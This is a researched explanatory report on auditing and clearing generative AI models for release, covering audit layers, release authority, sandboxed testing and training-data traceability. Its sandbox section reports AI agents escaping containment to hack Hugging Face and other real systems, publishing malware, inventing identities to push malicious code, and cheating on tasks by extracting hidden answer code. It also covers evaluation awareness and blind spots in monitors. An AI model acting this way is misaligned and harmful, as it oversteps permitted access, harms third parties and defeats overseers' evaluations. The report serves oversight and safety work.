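# Clearing generative AI for public release: the evidence required, who checks it and who enforces it

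## What pre-release clearance means and where the proposal comes from

Pre-release clearance, also called a "release gate", would require a developer to get an outside auditor's approval before offering a generative AI model to the general public. The auditor could approve the model only after the developer had shown that the model's sources are traceable and that the model is safe. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. The model is the trained program underneath such a product.

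The demand for traceable sources covers two things. Answer traceability means that if a chatbot tells a patient that a drug halves the risk of a stroke and cites a journal article, the patient's doctor can find the article and check that it supports the statement. Training-data traceability means that the developer keeps checkable records of what data it trained the model on, where the data came from and on what terms. A developer can meet one demand and fail the other. A chatbot with a search engine may link every statement to a real page while the company keeps its training data secret, and a model with fully documented training data can still invent a reference.

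"Safety" is a broader term still. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, sorts the risks into four groups: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as errors that harm the user; theft of the model or of user data; and social effects, such as addiction to chatbots. A developer who had to address all four would have far more to prove than one who had to rule out help with weapons, so two people who agree that a model must be "safe" before release may have quite different rules in mind.

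Developers can already publish a description of their data and a report on their tests, and some do. The proposal's two demands are stronger because developers would also have to wait for the auditor's agreement before release.

### From training to wide release

Before releasing a model, a developer trains it by running a very large collection of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts that data well. Further training, called fine-tuning, turns the result into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) points out that data curation, initial training and fine-tuning overlap in messy ways, and that people keep retraining open-source models and uploading new copies, so an auditor may not know which version to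 examine, or when.

Next, the developer's staff run internal evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how it behaves, and try to provoke it into misbehaving, which is called red teaming. They often do this in a contained test environment, a computer set-up meant to keep the model away from real users and outside systems. These staff work for a company that is also racing to launch. Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest in this, including pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early.

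Some developers then let outsiders in. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers went on to fix, according to Brundage and colleagues. This is useful evidence that outside testing can change a model before the public gets it. It is weaker evidence for a veto, since the developers in these cases made the fixes without one. Developers usually grant such access through one-off contracts, and they can influence the timing and scope of the work and what the testers publish. (Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, and so have a professional interest in more auditing.)

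After that, a developer may give limited access to selected customers or researchers. Finally, it releases the model widely through a product, a paid interface for other companies' software, or downloadable weights, which the developer can't recall once people have copied them.

A check just before wide release misses some dangers that arise earlier or later. A company can use a model internally for months without releasing it, and someone can steal it during that time, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, not only its public products. After release, the developer keeps changing the model and the software around it, and an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that findings expire when the assumptions behind them stop holding, with new reviews after major changes and automated monitoring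 in between.

### A test result, an audit opinion and a permission

If testers send a model 1,000 requests for help with a cyberattack and it refuses 990 of them, the 99% refusal rate is a test result, and nobody has yet judged whether that rate is good enough.

An audit opinion is a judgement on whether a claim is true or a standard is met. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a model or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit can combine the two. A qualified party systematically examines the evidence and gives assurance that the company's information is accurate, that it meets the relevant standard, or both. For the 1,000 requests, an auditor would check whether they resemble what a real attacker would try, whether the developer left out an earlier and worse run, and whether 99% satisfies the developer's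 own safety policy.

Audit opinions also differ in strength. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, describing the first as the peak of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

Certification is narrower than an audit. *Proof of claims and trustworthiness*, part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, gives one definition, in which an independent body states that a system has met criteria set in advance. An independent evaluation has to come first. Mökander and colleagues warn against treating audits and certificates as the same thing, because a certifier needs separate standards, fixed beforehand, and institutions that protect the integrity of the process.

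Standards of that kind are hard to write for a general-purpose model. Mökander and colleagues distinguish a compliance audit, in which the auditor compares a system with a predefined benchmark, from a risk audit, in which the auditor asks open-ended questions about how the system works and what could go wrong. They doubt that anyone can write standards covering even most of the harms of a model that thousands of companies may adapt. If they are right, a certificate for such a model would cover only the aspects of safety that someone had managed to turn into criteria, and the public might easily assume it covered more.

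Permission to release is a decision by someone who has the power to refuse, and evidence alone does not settle it. In the example, someone still has to decide whether ten failures in a thousand are tolerable, given what an attacker could do with ten answers and what everyone else would lose if the model stayed in testing. Permission can also exist without an audit, as it does whenever a developer launches a model on its own authority.

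### Where the proposal comes from

Scientists made an early and prominent call for an independent testing body because they were concerned about their own work. In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Claudi Bockting, a clinical psychologist in Amsterdam, and her colleagues van Dis, van Rooij, Zuidema and Bollen published a list of research priorities for ChatGPT in the journal *Nature*. They wanted "living" guidelines, which are continually revised as the technology changes. Bockting and van Dis then convened an invited summit. The University of Amsterdam Institute for Advanced Study's announcement, *Summit on responsible AI for science* (2023), lists participants from UNESCO's science-ethics committee, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the World Economic Forum. A second summit followed the same year.

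On 26 October 2023, the five authors published a comment in *Nature*, *Living guidelines for generative AI: why scientists must oversee its use*. In its one-sentence abstract, they call for a new scientific organisation, independent of the developers, that would test generative AI and certify it before it can harm research and erode public trust. Testing and certification are two parts of a clearance system. A release gate also requires developers to hold back a model until it is certified, and whether to impose that requirement is a separate choice.

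Scientists care about sources as well as safety because research depends on claims that others can check, and a language model can write a fluent paragraph whose references do not exist. *An Introduction to Generative Artificial Intelligence for Academics* makes the human author responsible for ensuring that every citation is accurate and real. Scientists also worry about training data, and *Ten simple rules for using large language models in science, version 1.0* lists the unspecified and possibly biased training data of commercial models among the unresolved problems for research.

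According to the University of Amsterdam Institute for Advanced Study's *Responsible use of generative AI for science and society* (2024), the organisers of a third summit, on 29 May 2024, wanted to identify priorities and "envisage the next steps towards establishing an independent auditing body". They invited selected scholars and experts from the OECD, UNESCO, the International Science Council and the European Commission, and closed the meeting to the public. Seven months after the *Nature* comment, the auditing body was still a plan. Claudi Bockting went further on chatbots used as psychologists. Her website, under *AI & Society*, quotes her from a February 2024 article as saying that companies should bring such applications to market only after scientific testing.

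The European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research are easily confused with the Amsterdam group's, but they are a separate document. They advise researchers, research organisations and funders on using the tools responsibly, according to UKRO's *European Commission Guidelines on the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Research*.

Policy experts had discussed release a few months before the *Nature* comment. On 31 May 2023, following a request from the G7 governments, the OECD held an online meeting of three co-chairs and 14 experts. It first asked them how governments might write rules for the "controlled release" of high-impact generative models. The OECD's *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* records several ideas that are now part of the case for clearance. Regulators, researchers, advocacy groups and auditors could preview a model and flag its shortcomings. Governments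 could borrow evidence standards from healthcare, which specify what the developer of a digital health product has to show about its benefits. This would move the burden of proof from outside critics to the company. Some participants thought that companies should not test their own systems in isolation and that independent experts should design the tests.

The same record contains much of the case against clearance. One written contribution warned against forcing products through lengthy certification by regulators and preferred quick, repeated oversight as products reach the market. Another, by contrast, held that the threat of harm was too great to rely on voluntary compliance. Some participants would regulate particular uses, such as those in healthcare, rather than the underlying technology. Participants cited the lack of effective enforcement as the main difficulty in regulating AI.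 Because the meeting had a non-attribution rule, the summary shows the range of opinion in the room but is a poor guide to how many people held each view.

### Three layers of audit

The scientists' one-sentence call and the OECD summary give little detail about what an auditor would examine. Mökander and colleagues are more specific, proposing audits at three layers: the developer, the model and the application.

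A governance audit covers the developer. The auditor reviews how the company manages quality and risk, maps who is responsible for what, and creates a record of the model's purpose, design, training and testing. Training-data traceability falls mostly under this audit because the auditor reviews how the company collected and processed its data.

In a model audit, the auditor examines the trained model before anyone adapts it for particular products. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing at least three properties: performance across many tasks, information security (how hard it is to extract training data from the model), and robustness (how well the model copes with unexpected inputs). They also want the auditor to review the training data for bias. They present the three properties as examples and leave room for others, but do not list answer traceability among them.

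An application audit covers a product built on the model, such as a hiring tool. The auditor checks whether the product's purpose is legal and fits the uses the model's developer intended, then assesses how it affects people, before launch and continuously afterwards. Much of the harm that depends on context, such as discrimination, shows up only at this layer.

The layers inform one another. The application auditor uses the model auditor's report on a model's limits to decide what to look for, and the developer should use logs from applications in use to revise the model. This is awkward for a release gate, because evidence from real use arrives after the decision to release. Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits of every developer of generative AI and use application audits more selectively. They set aside the questions of who should conduct the audits and how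 to make sure that anyone acts on the results.

### Who could hold the decision

The decision to release could rest with the developer, a private auditor, a government evaluator or a licensing authority.

In the United States, clearance rests mainly with the developer. Duball reported on 30 September 2026, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that the country would keep a self-regulatory approach after six large companies signed an accord centred on independent audits and internal controls. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). State laws in California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

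Giving a private auditor a veto would be a much larger change. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that companies like his should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, but a company could still launch whatever the audit found. A government could give a private auditor more authority by licensing it as an independent verification organisation. Mökander and colleagues see a trade-off in private auditors. Competition for business pushes them to keep up with the technology, but their dependence on the companies they audit raises the risk of collusion.

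A government evaluator has no such dependence. The British and American institutes already do this work, but in the tests Brundage and colleagues describe, the institutes supplied findings and the developers decided what to do about them.

Under a licence, a model stays in testing until the licensing authority approves it, which the authority could refuse to do, and the developer bears any delay. Several American proposals would instead let the government block a model, which would be released unless officials acted in time. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted such a power, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would let the government halt dangerous deployments.

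Anthropic, one of the companies that any such law would bind, has circulated a narrower draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, registered private evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The danger would have to be a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

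## Testing inside a contained environment

To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers have to let it try. They give it tools and a target inside a sandbox, a contained test environment where an attack should harm nobody. An auditor who relies on the results has to ask how well they predict the model's behaviour in public use. The auditor also has to ask whether the sandbox contained the model, because models under test reached real computer systems several times during 2026.

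### What goes into a test run and what comes out

A language model produces text, and the software around it, called a harness, carries out the commands it writes. In a contained test, those commands run on an isolated machine, usually a virtual computer, which exists only in software and which testers can delete afterwards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's sandboxes restrict which code a model can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world.

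Testers then give the model something to work on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) describes its cyber ranges, simulated networks that mimic real ones, where the model has to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. Testers can also simulate the tools. In some of Anthropic's tests, a second language model makes up the reply to every command, so nothing actually runs. A second model can also play the user.

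Network limits determine what the model can reach from inside the environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that cyber tests run without internet access by default, except for a single connection to the interface through which the harness reaches the model. The harness logs commands, replies and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. A monitor, often another model, can read the log during the run and stop the test, or testers can read it later.

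Testers choose the version of the model, its instructions, how much computing effort it may use and whether its safeguards are on. For cyber tests, they often switch off the filters that would block an attack in the public product, to measure what the underlying model can do. The tests produce a score for each task and a transcript, and the score can mislead without the transcript. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on its tasks, in one case by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

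### How long outside testers get

Recent outside testers have mostly had between a few days and three weeks for their tests. The table gives documented cases from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, starting 4 weeks before release |
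| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access 7 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One-week window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

The list is a rough guide. Its compiler used an AI model for the research, with spot checks, and could include only cases where somebody had published a duration. Testers may also have received an earlier version than the public did. Even so, the periods are short compared with the 20 or more business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks.

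Short testing periods limit what testers can conclude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, before the model's release on 5 February. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

Some outside evaluators now get more time to test. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November 2026 and that Apollo will have a team of six working inside the company for four months. The first assessments under these agreements cover models during training and internal use, and they don't lengthen the test window before any particular public release.

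### Why good results may not carry over to public use

A model can look worse in a test than it will be in public use, because the conditions differ. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure during a cyber evaluation. The company found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold under the harness and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses in public. An auditor who saw only the tests without safeguards would therefore overestimate the danger to ordinary users, but testing only the ChatGPT set-up would reveal little about what the model could do for somebody who got round the safeguards.

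Tests can also miss a problem because they differ from the conditions in which it appears. Anthropic (2026) reports that its pre-release audits gave no warning of the severe misbehaviour that later emerged in its cyber tests. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, but expects that other gaps remain. It describes building tests that accurately represent how a model behaves in use as an open research problem.

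Testers may also fail to draw out a model's full ability, a task that evaluators call elicitation. Much depends on how hard the model tries. The agents that drove the Hugging Face incident used a very large amount of reasoning effort, so a cheaper run of the same tests could have ended without trouble. (An agent here is a running copy of a model that works through a task with tools.)

Test results also depend on how the auditor scores cheating. METR measures ability by a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. When METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure, the horizon was about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It relied instead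 on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. If a clearance rule had set a limit of 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed with cheating counted as success and passed under either of the other methods.

A third difficulty is that models can recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which checks whether a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It later saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment to a substantial degree.

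Recognizing a simulation can also make a model behave worse, because it may do things there that it would not do to a real target. Anthropic recreated one of its 2026 incidents as a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, and Anthropic found that they acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The company is therefore cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems.

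Anthropic also edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 at points in the original transcript and reran the model from there. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. This weakens the argument that the model would have behaved well had it known the target was real. It also means that an auditor can't automatically discount bad behaviour because a model has written that it is in a simulation.

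### When models under test reached real systems

Three organisations disclosed such cases in the summer of 2026. Only at OpenAI did models break through isolation that was meant to hold.

In July, OpenAI was running a difficult cyber evaluation on several models when the agents got onto the internet by using previously unknown flaws in a software service they could reach from inside their sandboxes. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board and looked for answers on outside systems. At Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. The company had never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so a check before public release would not have covered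 it.

The tests encouraged this. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Many agents kept working after finding the right answer because they had read about the evaluation online and thought the grader would also check their method, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not do.

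OpenAI had not applied its product safeguards or its chain-of-thought monitors to these runs. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also commissioned an outside analysis from METR and Redwood Research, though Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

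OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another it published malicious software, which 15 real systems installed. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

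The models did not need to break out, because a mistake in an outside partner's set-up had left internet access open, although Anthropic had stated in its instructions that there was none. Anthropic first described this as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts without finding another case as severe. It also changed its explanation, saying that the models had tended to read evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. This revision matters to any auditor who receives a developer's first account of an incident, because Anthropic had based its own first account partly on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

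AISI's testers deliberately gave the agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. They ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, with the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17, spread across nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. The runs were not fully independent, since some agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Its general security monitoring detected the activity, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

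AISI traced the behaviour partly to the agent's persistence on a hard task. Nobody had told the agent to leave real people alone, and errors in some instructions had led it to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. In other runs, though, it misbehaved even when it had a permitted way to do the task.

### Showing that the container holds

All three organisations tightened their tests. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitors that can block an action during a run. Anthropic built a similar monitor and moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. Anthropic also asks outside partners to verify the network settings before every evaluation, confirm that the task has a solution and state the limits as instructions. Before they begin, it asks them to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet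 access.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by reward). After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that frontier training should have no live internet access and that sandboxing should not be the only protection.

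An incident at OpenAI shows why an auditor should test such measures as well as read about them. On 20 September, after the first round of changes, a model in training again obtained limited internet access. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the rebuilt environment. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, it groups their findings into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks.

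Auditors can start from ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing, published on 16 October by the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says they include a strict list of permitted network connections, planted markers that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds, and a check, before anyone restarts a model, that monitors and shutdown controls work. The agencies also want outside auditors to assess the controls.

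Tighter containment weakens the evidence, because tests without internet access can't reveal everything a real attacker could do with the model. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk.

### What a clearance could rest on

A contained test gives its firmest evidence when it shows that a model has a dangerous ability. If a model completes an attack in a sandbox, and the transcript shows that it didn't cheat, the auditor knows that this version has the ability, and the auditor can refuse clearance or demand safeguards. A test can also support a narrow claim about a particular safeguard. Anthropic checked its three main incidents against the cyber filters of its public model Claude Fable 5 and found that the filters would have blocked all of them. A separate monitor that reads the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because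 the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

A clean test result supports much less. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved far less, METR might worry more, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. METR thinks traditional pre-release testing cannot settle whether this has happened, because it lacks the necessary deep access to the developer's internal systems. This objection is strongest against a clearance based on a week of outside testing just before launch, and weaker if the auditor can also examine records from training and internal use.

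More time would help with some of the other weaknesses. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum wait before a company uses a new model internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because problems with groups of agents or very long tasks take longer to find. The developer would first file a digital fingerprint of the exact model with an auditor. If a release gate included that step, the auditor could at least confirm that the public was getting the model the testers had examined.

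## Tracing what a model was trained on

A digital fingerprint identifies a model but not the data it was trained on. To trace that data, an auditor needs a record of it, and few developers publish a detailed one.

### What the record would contain

With a complete record, an auditor could pick any document the developer used and find its dataset, original source, collection date, and the licence or consent that covered its use. The record would also state what the developer filtered out and why, and name the AI model that wrote any synthetic text. *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga et al., 2025) calls for audits of data quality, lineage and integrity that cover the whole life of the data and go beyond data-protection law. The report was written for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body whose members did not have to approve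 it.

Neither of the two main public disclosure rules goes that far. The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including an open-source one, to publish a summary of its training content. Officials set out the form of that summary in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's AB 2013, a state law in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their datasets. (China also regulates the training corpus itself, under rules that a later section covers.)

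| Item | Full record for an auditor | EU public summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Name, version and size of each | Names of large public datasets; total size in broad ranges | Sources or owners; approximate number of data points |
| Origin | Original address of each document | Top 10% of domains the developer scraped, by volume of content | No list of websites |
| Date | Collection date of each document | Period of scraping; latest collection date | Collection period; dates of first use |
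| Licence or consent | Terms for each source, with proof | Whether the developer has licensed data, and its type; how it respects opt-outs | Whether the data is copyrighted, bought or licensed |
| Filtering | Each rule and what it removed | Measures against illegal content | Cleaning and processing, with their purpose |
| Synthetic data | The model behind each item | Names of the models used, if they are on the market | Whether the developer used any |

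The ranges in the EU summary are broad. A developer reports its training text as less than 1 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), between 1 billion and 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion, so one model in the middle group could have been trained on up to 10,000 times as much text as another. Open Future, an advocacy group that had proposed its own blueprint for the template, objected in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had given up precise figures on size and composition.

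### How a web page loses its origin

Suppose a physiotherapist posts an article about back pain on her website in 2021, with a copyright notice. Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies large parts of the web and gives the copies away, collects the page and stores its address and the time of the visit, so at this point anyone can still trace the article.

A dataset maker then extracts the main text, discards menus and footers, including the copyright notice, and removes duplicates. If a health portal had copied the article, the maker may keep the portal's version, so the address in the dataset points to the wrong owner. The maker publishes the collection under an open licence that doesn't cover the articles in it, but a developer who downloads the collection can easily assume that it does.

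The developer mixes this dataset with others, cuts the text into tokens, joins the pieces into long sequences and shuffles them. Unless its software keeps the address with the text, the source can't be traced beyond this point, because the finished model's weights contain no list of sources. The developer may later have that model write thousands of practice questions about back pain and use them to train its successor. The physiotherapist's advice could well appear in them, but a record of the new dataset would list only the older model as the source.

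A writer whose article reached a developer through Common Crawl would learn little from the EU summary of the model's training data. The list of scraped domains covers only sites that the developer scraped itself or paid someone to scrape. Common Crawl belongs under public datasets, where the developer has to name it if it is large enough, but not the websites in it. Even when a developer scraped a site itself and left it off the list, the Commission only recommends that it answer the site's owner if asked.

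Licences get lost in the same way. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that more than 70% of the licences were missing on popular hosting sites and that more than half of those listed were wrong. The audit mostly covered datasets for fine-tuning, so the rates may not hold for the much larger collections used in initial training. In 2024 the group studied consent across 14,000 web domains. Within a single year, website owners had fully restricted at least 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection of web text. An auditor would therefore need to know when the developer collected each page as well as what its owner permits today.

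### What developers disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness. Training data was among the weakest areas. On average, companies earned 31% of the points for explaining how they acquired data and 15% for describing its properties, such as its size and mix of languages. Eight companies scored nothing on properties.

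| Company and model | How it acquired data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 58% | 40% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% |

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Seven companies disclosed which other models theirs were derived from. The average score across all subjects fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the researchers had made several indicators stricter. Of the companies contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

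These scores predate enforcement of the EU rule, and more companies have published something since. In March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not released a summary in the required form, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August. Later that month it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August.

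The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin (AIAL) searches for the summaries and grades them. By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, up from 39 in August, and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. The best grades went to small or publicly backed projects, such as those of the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. The lab uses its own scoring method, and its list of missing summaries is preliminary. For example, it found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it accepts that OpenAI might not need a second summary if Sol is a modified version of Luna.

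AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no provider had named the specific websites it scraped, although the template calls for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl but didn't give the version, so nobody can look up which pages it contained. Some didn't name their crawler, and website owners need that name to block it. Other wording was too vague to check, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

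Developers have even more room under California's AB 2013, which asks for a high-level summary, accepts general ranges and sets no specific penalty. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Office checks only whether the company has filled in the template properly, and the Commission says it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. A published summary is therefore the developer's own statement about its data, which an auditor would still have to verify before clearing a model for release.

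### How an auditor could check the record

The simplest check is to draw documents at random from the corpus and compare each with its entry in the record. The auditor needs access to the corpus and time to visit the original sources, because the licence label on a dataset may be wrong. If the auditor finds no errors in 3,000 random documents, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.1%. In a corpus of 3 billion documents, that could still mean up to 3 million bad entries. Sampling can therefore show whether a record is broadly accurate, but it is likely to miss anything rare.

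It also depends on the developer handing over the real corpus. An auditor can try to check this by testing the model itself. Models tend to give higher probability to text they were trained on than to new text, so researchers measure the probability of each word and look for suspiciously high values. This membership test requires access to the model's probabilities but not to the corpus. It works badly on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that such tests barely beat random guessing in most settings. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) used a more powerful method that requires training many comparison models. Given one text from the training set and one from outside it, this method would pick the right one less than 70% of the time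 under realistic conditions, compared with 50% for random guessing. That accuracy is too low to justify accusing a developer of hiding a book.

If a model reproduces long passages of a book word for word, that is much stronger evidence that it was trained on the book. Failing to reproduce a book doesn't show that the model wasn't trained on it, since models train on a great deal of text that they never repeat.

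If the auditor can search the training corpus, it can also check the model's answers for text that appears there. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its open OLMo models, finds long stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. It searches more than 4 trillion tokens within seconds. Because the matches are exact, errors arise mainly in interpreting them. The tool's developers caution that a match does not prove that the model wrote a sentence because of that document. OLMoTrace also misses paraphrases. A chatbot's citations do not show what it was trained on, because it may have looked up the pages after training. For a closed model, the developer would have to build a similar index and let the auditor query it.

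None of these checks proves that the developer trained this model on this corpus and nothing else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method that comes closer to proof. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and logs the data, its order and the code. It also files cryptographic fingerprints of these records so that it cannot change them later. A verifier can then rerun selected stretches of training to see whether they produce the saved copies, and check each copy for signs of recent training on the data logged for that point. The method caught a range of attempted deceptions in experiments on small language models. It would need far more computing power at the size of GPT-6 Astra, and small secret additions of data are hard to detect. It also works only if the developer starts logging before training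 begins, so a clearance rule based on it could not cover models that already exist.

### Secrecy, privacy and scale

Companies compete partly on how they choose and mix their data. xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets. The Commission accepted part of the trade-secret argument when it wrote the EU template, which requires companies to disclose very little about licensed data and nothing about the exact mix. The usual reply is that an auditor could inspect the details in confidence and publish only a conclusion. How well that works depends on how much access the auditor gets.

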